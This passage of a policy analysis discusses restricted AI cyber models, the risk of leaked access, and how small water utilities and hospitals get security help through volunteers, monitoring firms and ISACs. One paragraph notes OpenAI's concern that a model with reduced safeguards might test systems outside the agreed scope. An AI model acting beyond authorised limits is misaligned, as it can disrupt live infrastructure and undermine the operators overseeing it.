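The letter can be defended against Korman's objection if attackers have substitutes that defenders cannot use. A hospital's rules may forbid sending network data to a Chinese model that a criminal group is free to use. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, made this argument to SC Media. The argument justifies giving defenders good tools, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 was much better than the approved alternatives.

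Korman also pointed out that even if the appeal succeeded, most defenders would still have had no access to Mythos, because Anthropic reserved it for Glasswing's members. The October tiers have done more to widen defenders' access than the appeal could have.

### How much time restriction buys

OpenAI argued in April that advanced cyber capability was unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. It concluded that defenders need wide access before attackers catch up. The June letter said Chinese open models were only months behind the best American ones and suggested that China's government might have better models in private.

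OpenAI's published scores support part of this argument. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the more restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. Sol also did best on a harder test of building exploits when each model had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. Extra training seems to have mattered less here than the safeguards, the available time and the tools around the model. The safeguards don't stop someone from using a downloaded model that never had them.

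In June, Stamos himself said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable could demonstrate an individual flaw, but only the Mythos models could build a complete attack that ran by itself. He added that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and expect it to find every security bug. By August, OpenAI had reported using GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 serious flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system. This impressive result from a second American laboratory came about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though OpenAI also restricted its model.

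The restricted models have also kept improving. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, according to OpenAI figures relayed by TrustList. OpenAI rated the cyber risk of the first as High and that of the second, launched three months later, as Critical. If open models trail by several months, the best restricted models will stay ahead of them, but an attacker with August's capabilities could already do great harm to a utility running old software.

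Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, adds a historical reason for doubt: controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. The comparison is imperfect because people who use a model on Anthropic's servers never receive a copy of it. The company can therefore cut them off, which is impossible once a program has leaked. But people can still get in without permission. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* described an investigation into reports that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems.

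Anthropic replies that even a limited lead gives defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities". Many companies share this view, including some that want wider access. In August, 116 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter about a "limited window" to strengthen defences. OODA Loop reported that the signatories also called for better access for hospitals and water treatment plants.

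How much a few months' delay helps defenders depends on how quickly repairs reach operators. Suppose restricting access delays attackers by six months. Mozilla can find a flaw in Firefox, fix it and update most users well within that time. The hospital in the invented example may also be able to update its scanner in time, since the maker needs nine weeks from the report to release an update and the hospital then has to wait for a day when the scanner is free. A power station that can restart a controller only during annual maintenance may not be able to install the repair before the six months end.

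Restricting access in April gave vendors time to fix flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271. It helped operators much less, because they couldn't use the models and often couldn't install the patches quickly either. Extra time is most useful to defenders who can act on it, which is a good reason to admit vendors first and operators soon afterwards, before the public gets access or open models catch up.

### The risk of misuse

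Every additional member is another possible leak. If each of n organisations has a probability p of losing control of its account in a given year, and the losses are independent, the probability of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, an invented figure, the probability is about 5% with 50 members and about 86% with 2,000. Small operators may also be easier to steal from than Glasswing's first partners, since some share passwords with contractors or have nobody to notice a strange login.

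The best argument for tiers is that they limit what an intruder can do with a stolen account. Someone who broke into a small utility's Defense Access account would still be blocked from offensive work, and Anthropic could notice unusual requests and withdraw the account. Security keys make accounts harder to steal. These measures don't deal with a dishonest employee who has a genuine login, and monitoring may catch that person only after some damage is done.

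Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. It considers products that return only a patch or a security alert much safer. Customers of these products never prompt the model, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. But such products handle only the problems their makers anticipated. The case for direct access is that hospitals and utilities differ in odd ways, so a fixed product might well miss a problem such as a contractor's forgotten connection.

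OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means the model doing something its user did not want, such as testing a machine outside the agreed limits. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to stay within authorised scope. The company also advises members to work in an isolated environment without access to sensitive live systems.

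A bank can follow that advice by copying its systems into a laboratory. A small utility often has just one set of pump controls, which is in use. It can safely give a model copies of its configuration files and network records, which should reveal open connections and outdated software. Letting the model probe the controls would be reckless without an engineer present. As of June, OpenAI's trusted access rules also let members test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. A hospital that owns its scanner but only licenses the software inside may need the maker's consent.

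### Who gains from equal access

Suppose a bank and a water utility both start with 100 serious weaknesses and both get the same model, which detects 90% of the weaknesses in anything they show it. The bank has a complete inventory, so it can show the model 95% of its systems, and its engineers fix 80% of what the model reports. The utility can show it 30% and fix 20%:

- Bank: 100 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 68 weaknesses removed
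- Utility: 100 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.20 ≈ 5 weaknesses removed

The bank and the utility start with the same number of weaknesses, but the bank ends with about 32 and the utility with about 95. A better model would widen the gap, because the utility's main difficulties are knowing what it owns and repairing it.

This objection doesn't justify keeping the model from the bank, since the bank's customers are safer and the utility is slightly better off too. But the utility could be worse off if criminals who find banks harder to attack turn to water systems. It is hard to predict how many would, because a utility usually has less money to steal.

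Models may also help with the inventory. OpenAI lists mapping systems as the first step of Daybreak's method, and a model could compare network records with old invoices to identify equipment that nobody remembers. If the utility keeps no such records, someone would have to walk around the pump station and write down what is there.

Expert help can make access much more productive. In Patch the Planet, a project that OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, specialists check the models' findings and work with open-source maintainers on repairs. By November the project covered 65 software projects and had identified 1,885 issues. The teams had produced 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458 of them (69%). Those are good results, but the maintainers knew their own code and had specialists' help. A utility with neither advantage may be better served by OpenAI's partner programme,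 which offers its models through security firms' products and services, than by its own account.

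## Doing the work for operators that lack staff

Some operators have nobody who could use a model. Jake Braun founded DEF CON Franklin, a group that sends volunteer security experts to rural water utilities. He told Cybersecurity Dive about a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. Alerts and assessments do little for such a utility, he said, because "there's nobody to go do anything with it".

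Someone on site has to act on a vendor's patch, an ISAC's warning or a model's report. If the operator has nobody to do that, a better patch or a faster warning won't help, and an outsider has to do the work.

In the earlier illustration, operators received only 12% of the possible protection. Suppose vendors still fix 80% of the flaws, but a firm that looks after a utility's systems hears of 95% of the fixes instead of 50%, and installs 80% of those in time instead of 30%:

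0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.61

That utility now receives 61% of the protection, because the firm improves both weak steps. But only the firm's customers gain, so if such firms looked after one utility in a hundred, the average across all utilities would rise from 12% to about 12.5%.

### What large and small operators can spare

AI findings can create a lot of work even for a well-staffed organisation. Bank of America temporarily added 1,000 outside contractors to its 3,000 existing staff to work through patches and other fixes for flaws that Mythos and other AI models had found (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*). The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in the quarter, but that sum also covered anti-money-laundering work, so the number of contractors is a better measure of how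 much work the flaws created.

The same one-third increase would give the invented rural hospital, with its two IT staff, less than one extra person.

Many small water utilities run aging equipment with minimal IT or security staff, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. The paper reports that more than 97% of the 156,000 public water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 customers. That total includes systems that serve a single school or factory. Of the roughly 50,000 community systems, which supply towns and neighbourhoods, 91%, or about 45,500, serve fewer than 10,000 people.

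Suppose each of these operators needed a specialist for one day a month. At 21 working days a month, the country would need about 2,200 full-time specialists, more than twice as many as Bank of America hired. The United States is probably large enough to supply them. But a small utility can't hire a specialist for just one day a month, so some other organization has to employ the specialists and share them among utilities.

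Chelsie Johnson, the superintendent of public works in Wilder, Idaho, told Cybersecurity Dive about running a whole city "with two or three people". Her first concern is that 1,500 residents have water in the morning. She said the city could never afford a ransom, but it also has little money for IT spending whose benefits are hard to see. It is reasonable for her to put urgent repairs, such as fixing a broken pipe, ahead of preparing for an attack that may never come.

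Patching times reflect this. In the survey that IAPS cited, only 15% of organisations patched at least once a month. The smallest operators are probably even slower, because surveys tend to reach organisations that have staff to answer them.

Training existing staff would cost less than sending specialists. The Cyber Readiness Institute and a centre at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies ran a Microsoft-sponsored pilot to test whether free, self-paced training could measurably improve the readiness of small and medium-sized utilities. They sought up to 200 utilities over two years. Training suits habits such as choosing passwords and recognising fraudulent emails. But it takes up staff time, and a course on passwords won't enable a pump operator to reconfigure a firewall.

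### Why pumps and scanners stay unpatched

Even utilities with money and staff often leave their pump controls unpatched. The controllers and industrial networks run plants for decades, Constantin wrote, and operators often cannot take them offline, so known flaws can go unfixed for years. IT consultants in the water industry also frequently install equipment without documenting their work, so the operator may not know which controller a patch is for, or how to restore the old settings if the patch fails. A failed update is more serious on a pump controller than on an office computer because staff may have to turn valves by hand.

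The maker of a medical device, such as a scanner, controls its software even after a hospital buys it. A hospital that installs an ordinary Windows patch on its own may cause the device to malfunction or lose the maker's support. The US Food and Drug Administration generally does not need to review changes that only strengthen a device's security. Most of the delay comes instead from the maker's testing and from waiting for a day when no patient needs the machine.

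A specialist can still protect such equipment without touching its software. Usually the fastest way is to take it off the public internet, so that attackers elsewhere can't reach it directly. Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI*, a guide for its customers, identifies internet-facing systems as the most vulnerable to AI threats. If staff need to adjust the pumps from home, the specialist can protect the connection with a login that requires a second proof of identity.

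Segmentation divides a network into parts with a firewall between them. The firewall might let the pump controls send readings to the office but block all traffic the other way, so an intruder who gets into the billing computer cannot easily reach the pumps. Somebody first has to map the network and learn which connections the plant needs, since a wrong rule could cut off readings that operators rely on.

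Monitoring helps with whatever danger remains. Small utilities can improve it on a limited budget, even without a full-time security team, according to *Who's Watching The PLCs?*, a Water Online article about programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run pumps and valves. But a person still has to respond when monitoring detects an attack.

These measures offer some protection even against flaws nobody has found yet. A specialist can also put them in place without telling the utility about any particular unpatched flaw, which avoids much of the risk of a leak.

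### The schemes on offer

Operators in the United States can already get several kinds of outside help.

| Scheme | What the operator receives | Who can get it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's scanning | Scans for weaknesses | Utilities that send a request and complete a form | Federal government |
| Scan for Good | AI tests of systems on the public internet, and help with repairs | Any infrastructure operator may apply | Wiz |
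| Water Watch Center | Network monitoring, alerts and volunteer help | Water utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people | Grants |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Work by firms that use Anthropic's models | Customers of the eleven partner firms | Not announced for computing costs |

CISA's service requires little work from a utility. Scanning begins about ten days after sign-up, according to *Free Tools to Assist with Cybersecurity*, a guide for water utilities. The utility still has to read the results and act on them.

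#### Scan for Good

Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, launched Scan for Good on 24 September with help from Google DeepMind and guidance from CISA. It invited all infrastructure operators to apply (Geller, 2026, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals*). With the owner's authorisation, an AI system called Red Agent examines websites and applications that anyone can reach from the internet.

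Many of the weaknesses it looks for are combinations of conditions, such as a setting, a user's permissions and an application's behaviour, that may be harmless separately but together give an intruder a way in. Vendors can't patch these combinations, because they aren't flaws in a vendor's code and each exists only at one organisation. Wiz's researchers confirm each finding only as far as needed to show its effect, then tell the owner privately and help with the repair.

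*Scan for Good* (Luttwak and Nagli, 2026), written for the company, reports that owners have fixed hundreds of exposures as a result. At a private hospital, an unsafe upload feature on the appointment-booking site gave control of a server and exposed patients' clinical information. At a public hospital, anyone online could have taken over the channel that sends alerts to mobile phones throughout the building. A rail operator's open database would have let an intruder change routes, schedules and service announcements.

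The cases are good evidence that AI can find dangerous problems at organisations with few security staff, and that these organisations will fix them with help. They are weaker evidence about physical equipment such as pumps, because Wiz's published examples are mostly websites, databases and online services. Several of these belong to technology companies with their own engineers. Testing from the internet also cannot detect an old controller on an internal network, or a password that a contractor uses for every client. The number of exposures fixed also doesn't show what share of those found were fixed.

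#### DEF CON Franklin and the Water Watch Center

Franklin began in late 2024 as a joint project of the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), the DEF CON hacker conference and the University of Chicago's public policy school. Its volunteers helped utilities change default passwords, require a second proof of identity and map their networks. They also helped write attack response plans, which almost none of the utilities had.

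By August 2026, the group had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states and was still working with six of the utilities. Most engagements were meant to be short, and volunteers remained available by phone afterwards, but some utilities dropped out because other duties, such as replacing lead pipes, took up their time.

Franklin had recruited 450 experts, according to The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center*, but had sent out only about 6% of them. Finding utilities, gaining their trust and getting an hour of the superintendent's time seems to have been harder than recruiting volunteers. Many volunteers came from large organisations and expected to change much more, and much sooner, than a small utility could manage.

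In August 2026, the group turned to paid help. Hackers had just attacked water systems in at least 12 states, in a campaign that officials tentatively linked to Iran. Municipal Sewer & Water's *Water Watch Center launches to defend rural utilities from cyberattacks* (2026) called it potentially the most widespread nation-state attack on American water systems.

Under the new scheme, Franklin pays commercial security firms to protect small utilities, which are charged nothing (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). The firms monitor each utility's network remotely and investigate signs of trouble, a service called managed detection and response. Franklin chose the five firms (Defendify, Legato Security, L1 Secure, Rapid7 and Sentinel Technologies) because they already had water utilities as customers.

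The firm's software looks for attacks and vulnerabilities on the utility's network. If it detects one, the firm sends the utility an alert and a report. The utility then fixes the problem itself or asks for one of Franklin's volunteers. The firms also pass information about threats and patches to the Water Watch Center, a hub that the NRWA runs. The centre plans to share the information with WaterISAC, the water sector's ISAC, after removing details that could identify a utility.

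Such a network could also distribute findings from restricted models. If a Glasswing partner wrote a detection rule for an attack on a pump controller, five firms could apply it for all their water customers without any superintendent having to read about it first.

The centre is growing but still tiny. On 20 November, it announced that it was providing free monitoring and assistance to utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). More than 100 systems had contacted it since August (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). Some of them may not yet have monitoring, and even if all do, they are about 0.2% of the 45,500 small community systems. Braun wants to add "tens of thousands" of utilities. At roughly seven new contacts a week, the centre would need more than 50 years to reach 20,000.

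That pace should improve, because the first months of such a scheme are mostly spent setting it up. The vendors can also recruit utilities themselves, and Maryland's cybersecurity programme is helping to enrol rural ones in the state. But Braun said connecting utilities to the monitoring services turned out to be one of the most expensive parts of the process, and more grants for software would not make that step cheaper.

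#### Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

Anthropic launched its programme on 8 October to help the firms that protect operational technology. The eleven founding partners include the industrial security firms Dragos and Nozomi Networks, the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte, and Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers. The partners receive Anthropic's frontier models, threat research and on-site help from its engineers, which they use to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems.

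A partner such as Rockwell could be especially useful because it can fix flaws in its own controllers and then help its customers install the fixes. A security firm working alone might have to wait months for the manufacturer to act.

Operators benefit through a partner they already use. A large power company probably has a contract with one of the eleven, but Braun's two-person utility almost certainly doesn't. Anthropic describes the first participants as a small cohort that will help it learn which strategies work, so the programme is closer to a trial than a national service. Anthropic said that several partners were already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities and help customers do the same, but it has not published programme figures showing how much safer those customers are.

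Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, noted that Anthropic did not say who will pay for the computing or whether partners get the models free. Sabin also found it unclear how partners will test repairs without disrupting a utility's service. One way is to use a replica. The Water Watch Center's organisers are working with Vanderbilt University and the US military on digital replicas of water systems, where experts can safely try out automated defences. But a replica is only as accurate as the records used to build it, and many small utilities have few records.

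Anthropic also runs a related scheme, started in June, for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Johnson reported that the company had offered models and technical support to more than half of the states and to large infrastructure operators, for tasks such as patching code and responding to incidents. States may be better able than the eleven partners to reach small towns, because many states already run security programmes for them.

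#### Findings without the model

Since August, Anthropic has also let partners build products that give customers Mythos 5's findings but not access to the model. Customers see only a patch, an alert or a suggested change.

Suppose a security firm looks after the invented rural hospital. The firm's product lists the software on each machine, and the model recognises the vulnerable remote-access component inside the scanner's maintenance program. The product then recommends blocking outside connections to that component. An analyst at the firm checks that the scanner will still work, agrees on a time with the hospital and makes the change, without anyone at the hospital needing to know what Mythos is.

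Fewer organisations then hold accounts that an intruder could steal. If each account carries the invented 0.1% annual risk used earlier, the chance of losing at least one in a year falls from 86% with 2,000 utilities to 0.5% with five firms. This somewhat understates the firms' risk, since each is a more attractive target than any one utility.

Someone still has to check what the model suggests. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) described the August expansion as AI-assisted scanning for enterprise security teams, with safeguards and required human review. A hospital with two IT staff has no such team, so these products are useful to small operators when the supplier also reviews the suggestions and makes the changes.

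### What the August letter asked for

The open letter of 27 August, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed with more than 100 others, set out what different groups should do before AI-enabled attacks become common. The other signatories included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, telecoms firms, financial companies and think tanks. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, summarised their requests:

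- Every organisation should raise its security standards, fix its "highest-risk weaknesses" and demand more of the products it buys.
- Security and technology companies should build AI defences that infrastructure operators can actually deploy, and share threat intelligence with each other.
- Governments should improve the channels for sharing actionable intelligence, coordinate defence and fund it.
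- AI developers should give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents, with "significant funding, training, and hands-on support", especially for infrastructure providers.

The last request comes closest to doing the work for operators, because it covers practical help as well as access. The first is the least realistic for a town like Wilder, which has few people and little money to raise its standards.

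The signatories did not commit themselves to any deadline or sum, but two of them soon acted on some of the letter's recommendations. OpenAI made its $1 billion commitment in September, and Anthropic launched its infrastructure programme in October. Both may have been planning these steps already, and nothing in the letter holds the other signatories to their own advice.

### Whether free help lasts and whether anyone acts on it

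Most of this help depends on donors or companies that could stop paying. Craigslist founder Craig Newmark provided seed money for the Water Watch Center, and in August Braun was waiting to hear about two larger grants. He said the group could sustain its current work but would need far more money to reach tens of thousands of utilities. OpenAI wants recipients to use its subsidised access within six months, and Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund consists of credits, which run out.

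Losing the help could leave a utility worse off than before if it had stopped checking its own systems. The damage would be smaller where the helper had made a lasting change. Once a specialist has taken a pump controller off the internet or separated it from the billing network, the protection continues after the grant ends, although somebody must make sure the next contractor doesn't undo it. Monitoring stops when the funding ends. A funder that can't promise several years of support should therefore pay for lasting changes first.

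Free services can also cost too much to use. Franklin reviewed the free services that security companies offer water utilities and found most of them useless in practice. One required the utility to buy an expensive device first, and another produced data that only an expensive consultant could interpret. Braun called such services "free like a puppy", meaning that they bring later expenses. Utilities had come under pressure to explain why they turned these offers down, and the review suggests they had good reason.

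Free scans may add to a list that nobody works through. Google Cloud advises customers to decide which scans and systems matter most before they begin, so that the results don't overwhelm the people who sort them. Suppose a scan gives a utility 40 findings, each takes four hours to fix, and its operator can spare two hours a week. Fixing them all would take 80 weeks. If five of the findings concern equipment reachable from the internet, the operator could fix those first, in ten weeks. A visiting specialist could fix the same five in less than three working days.

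So the number of findings is a poor measure of success for these schemes. Scan for Good at least reports exposures that owners fixed, and its researchers help with the repair. OSS Scanner deals with the same problem by favouring open-source projects that can keep up with its reports.

The objection that volunteers don't scale is largely right. Braun himself, who previously worked on election security, expected water to need "10 times the effort" for similarly unsatisfying progress. Occasional visits can't replace a service that watches a network every night. But the volunteers' help also spreads beyond the utilities they visit. In Wilder, a volunteer named David Armstrong set out steps over a handful of meetings, and Johnson carried them out. She then showed officials from neighbouring cities how to set up a second proof of identity, and planned to explain passkeys, a safer replacement for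 passwords, at their next meeting.

Johnson's experience also suggests that some operators don't need everything done for them. Wilder had no security staff, but she did much of the work herself once someone she trusted had told her what to do and in what order. Utilities with someone like her may need an adviser more than a contractor, which would leave paid specialists more time for utilities that have no one to do the work.

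Braun acknowledged that the monitoring firms have a financial incentive to recruit utilities. A firm that installs its software for free may, after two years, hold the utility's only network map and all its security records. When the grant ends, the utility must either pay the firm's price or start again with another supplier.

Depending on a monitoring firm is a drawback, but having no monitoring is worse. A funder can limit the dependence through contracts that require the firm to hand over the network map and records on request and that fix the price for several years after the grant. Franklin began with five firms that offer their services in different ways so that it could compare them, which also gives it alternatives if one performs badly or becomes too expensive.

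### The case for public funding

Braun doesn't think philanthropy can do this alone. "Eventually, the federal government has to step in and pay for this," he said. The Farm Bill, the main agricultural law, already funds help for rural water systems through a contract with the NRWA, and Braun thinks Congress could increase that funding. The main advantage is that the NRWA's state affiliates already serve more than 31,000 utilities, so Congress would not have to create a new body to find them.

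The programme need not be very expensive. Suppose monitoring a small utility costs $2,000 a year and two days of a specialist's work cost another $3,000. Covering all 45,500 small community systems would then cost about $230 million a year, less than a quarter of OpenAI's one-time commitment of $1 billion. These prices are invented, and finding and enrolling the utilities would add to them. Even at twice the price, the programme would be a modest expense for a national government.

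Public money also makes sense because much of the benefit goes to others. When a utility keeps its pumps running, it protects the local hospital, the fire service and every business in town, none of which pays for its security. A town of 1,500 people that considers only its own costs and benefits will therefore spend less than would be best for the region. The attacks in August strengthened the case for public money, since a small town can't reasonably defend itself against a foreign state. The water association AWWA wrote to congressional leaders that month to urge support for utilities' continued investment in cybersecurity.

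The government has begun on a small scale, with a water-security pilot that the White House launched in Texas at the end of August, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said its lessons would inform a possible expansion to other states and rural communities. However, the federal government has been reducing its support for critical infrastructure elsewhere, and several states are short of money.

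Public funding can also fail if it comes without obligations, because a town's superintendent may accept the monitoring and then ignore the alerts in favour of more urgent repairs. Rules without funding force utilities to pass the cost on to customers, which is why water groups, including the NRWA, fought earlier federal cybersecurity rules. New York and some other states now set security requirements for water systems and offer grants to pay for the defences. This seems the most sensible arrangement, provided that the grants also cover people's time. If they cover only software, a utility with two employees will receive more alerts but still have nobody to act on them.

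## Sectors without a trusted intermediary

Even an operator with someone to act on a warning has to get it from a source it trusts. A trusted intermediary is a body that operators in a sector rely on to receive, check and pass on sensitive security information. FS-ISAC does this for banks. Water utilities, hospitals and local governments each have an ISAC too, but many smaller organizations in these sectors aren't members.

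### What an intermediary needs

Suppose the bank in the invented example wants every affected water utility to switch off remote access before the patch is ready. A sector body could carry that warning well only if it met six conditions:

- It can contact most operators in the sector, including the smallest.
- Its analysts know the sector's equipment well enough to say which products contain the flaw and which workaround is safe.
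- It has secure channels, and members who respect its rules on forwarding.
- The law protects companies that give it information.
- Its funding is steady enough to keep its analysts and contacts from year to year.
- Operators trust it enough to switch something off on its advice.

A body that fails one of these conditions can still pass on less sensitive findings, such as news of a released patch.

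Legal protection for sharing cybersecurity information hardly varies between American sectors, because they all rely on the same temporary law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that the existing protections predate threats such as prompt manipulation and model poisoning, so companies have no legal footing for sharing information about them. His concern applies to attacks on AI systems, not to ordinary software flaws, which the Act covers.

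### Water

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found on Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. Crews took the plant offline, and the city asked residents to save water while it drew on a tank. Workers ran the pump by hand and restored the flow within a couple of hours. Plymouth had trouble communicating with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and also switched to manual operation. Within days, the FBI had confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states.

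The attackers' methods were simple. They looked for internet-connected Rockwell Automation controllers, often with weak passwords or none, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). They then changed the passwords to lock operators out. Some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water. President Trump disputed the suspected link to Iran and blamed Minnesota officials.

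In April, CISA had published an advisory about Iranian-linked attacks on such controllers, and it updated the advisory on 22 July, four days before the attacks in Minnesota. The remedy was to take the controllers off the internet and change their passwords, which didn't take a restricted AI model to work out. This advice was public and free, but many utilities either missed it or didn't act on it.

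WaterISAC quickly held a call for its 400 or so members to pass on federal intelligence about the attacks, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed with a webinar open to everyone (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*). CISA also sent water industry members a memo urging utilities to take exposed systems down (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). Utilities outside these groups had to wait for the public webinar, the federal alert or the news. It is hard to say how much membership would have helped, because the published accounts don't show how many victims were members.

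About 420 of the country's roughly 151,000 water systems, or 0.3%, take part in WaterISAC. Only about a third of the 151,000 serve residential communities all year, but 420 is still less than 1% of those. A utility can protect itself without joining, so Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology was too harsh when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "under half a percent" of water plants were paying attention to cybersecurity. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, for example, has kept internet-connected technology out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

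WaterISAC's reach looks much greater when measured by people served, because most big cities have joined even though most towns like Braham haven't. In July 2024, it had just over 600 members, more than 70% of them utilities, and together they served about 231 million Americans, nearly 70% of the population, according to WaterISAC (2024).

Small water systems may not join WaterISAC because their superintendents have never heard of it or doubt that anyone will have time to read its alerts. Price probably isn't the main reason. A utility serving 3,300 people or fewer pays $125 a year, while the largest combined water and wastewater systems pay $11,800. Even at $325 each, the rate for the next size of water-only system, membership for all 45,500 small community systems would cost less than $15 million a year.

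On 16 July, ten days before the attacks, WaterISAC and the NRWA began offering 12 months of free WaterISAC membership to NRWA utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. The previous limit was 3,300, according to WaterISAC (2026). Utilities can apply until 31 December, and free membership after the first year depends on a new agreement between the two bodies.

The partnership is meant to serve 20,000 of the smallest utilities, as Starks (2026) reported in *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks*. If only a tenth of them joined, WaterISAC would have nearly six times as many utilities as it does now. It would then need to work differently, because analysts who can take calls from 400 utilities can't take them from thousands.

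On 30 September, WaterISAC announced that it would use a sharing platform from Cyware, partly because other ISACs already work with the company. Cyware says the platform will allow sharing between sectors, which could help when one flaw affects a bank, a hospital and a water utility at once. Large utilities and WaterISAC's analysts will benefit first. A utility with two employees has no security system to connect to the platform, so somebody will still have to turn the platform's output into a short instruction.

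WaterISAC also makes some of its work public. Its report on incidents from April to June 2026 is for members only, but WaterISAC (2026) published a one-page summary that anyone can read. Seventy organisations answered the survey for that report, a small sample for a whole sector. The report came out three months after the period it covers, which is soon enough for studying trends, and urgent notices go out separately. On 28 September, for instance, WaterISAC issued a public warning about zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler network equipment.

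WaterISAC has specialised analysts, members-only channels and its members' trust, but it doesn't yet reach most of the utilities that need it.

### Health

Health-ISAC serves more than 1,000 organisations, according to Redox's *An Information Hub* (2025), a podcast page. That number is hard to convert into a share of American hospitals, because membership is open to many kinds of health organisations in more than 60 countries and a single member may run dozens of hospitals.

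Health-ISAC's fees start at $2,400 a year for organisations with revenue below $100 million and rise to $95,000, with special rates for nonprofits. The lowest fee is 19 times WaterISAC's, and small members pay a larger share of their revenue than large ones do. A rural hospital could usually afford $2,400, but it would also need someone to read the alerts. Joining a sharing network typically means designating staff to receive and act on them, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Rural Hospitals Turn to Threat Intelligence Networks to Strengthen Cybersecurity Defenses*. Health-ISAC acknowledges that such networks tend to focus on major hospital groups, insurers and government agencies, and that rural hospitals are often overlooked.

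Health-ISAC can notice campaigns that no single hospital could, because a hospital that receives one strange call has no reason to suspect a wider attack. In September, it warned that a group called ShinyHunters was tricking healthcare staff by phone into giving up their logins. Social-engineering attacks had hit more than a dozen of its members over the previous couple of months, as Jones (2026) reported in *Threat groups ramp up social-engineering attacks against healthcare sector*.

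Some of these warnings reach hospitals outside the ISAC. On 29 June, a security firm saw attackers trying to exploit a critical flaw in LoadMaster, a device that spreads network traffic across servers. Two days later, Health-ISAC's *Observed Exploitation Attempts Targeting Critical Progress Kemp LoadMaster Vulnerability (CVE-2026-8037)* (2026) told hospitals to check their settings and install the patch. The American Hospital Association (AHA) posted this public bulletin on its website. The AHA also sends its members Health-ISAC's daily headlines, which carry the GREEN label.

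This arrangement works well for released patches but would not for an unpatched flaw, because Health-ISAC would label that AMBER or RED, and the AHA could not then send it to thousands of hospitals.

Large health systems have also asked for a more direct role. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil, the chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida, said that health systems "need to be at the table" with AI developers. If a large health system got access to a restricted model, it would be well placed to tell Health-ISAC about flaws in hospital equipment, but a rural hospital would benefit only if Health-ISAC could reach it.

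One remedy is to subsidize Health-ISAC membership for small hospitals. Greg Garcia, who directs cybersecurity for the health sector's coordinating council, recommended this to Senator Maggie Hassan, according to Health-ISAC. Membership for 1,000 small hospitals at the lowest standard rate would cost $2.4 million a year. The money would be better spent if some of it paid an analyst to write a short weekly list for hospitals with one or two IT staff.

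### Local government

The MS-ISAC used to come closest to covering a whole sector, including small members. It offered state and local governments free membership for more than 20 years and had roughly 19,000 members, according to *The Big Shift*. Federal funding ended on 30 September 2025, and the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that runs the MS-ISAC, began charging fees.

Many members left the MS-ISAC. Some could not afford the fees, and some states had already passed their budgets for the year. By mid-June 2026, it had 21 states, two territories and about 2,700 local jurisdictions, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. The local jurisdictions include school districts, police departments and hospitals as well as towns.

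The Center for Internet Security's *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* gives a higher figure of over 5,000 members under the new model. The two figures may come from different dates or different ways of counting members. By either figure, the MS-ISAC has lost well over half of its old membership.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) bases each membership fee on the organisation's annual operating budget. According to its *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*, a town gets a quote by registering on a website and selecting its budget tier. CIS has also offered discounts to attract new members.

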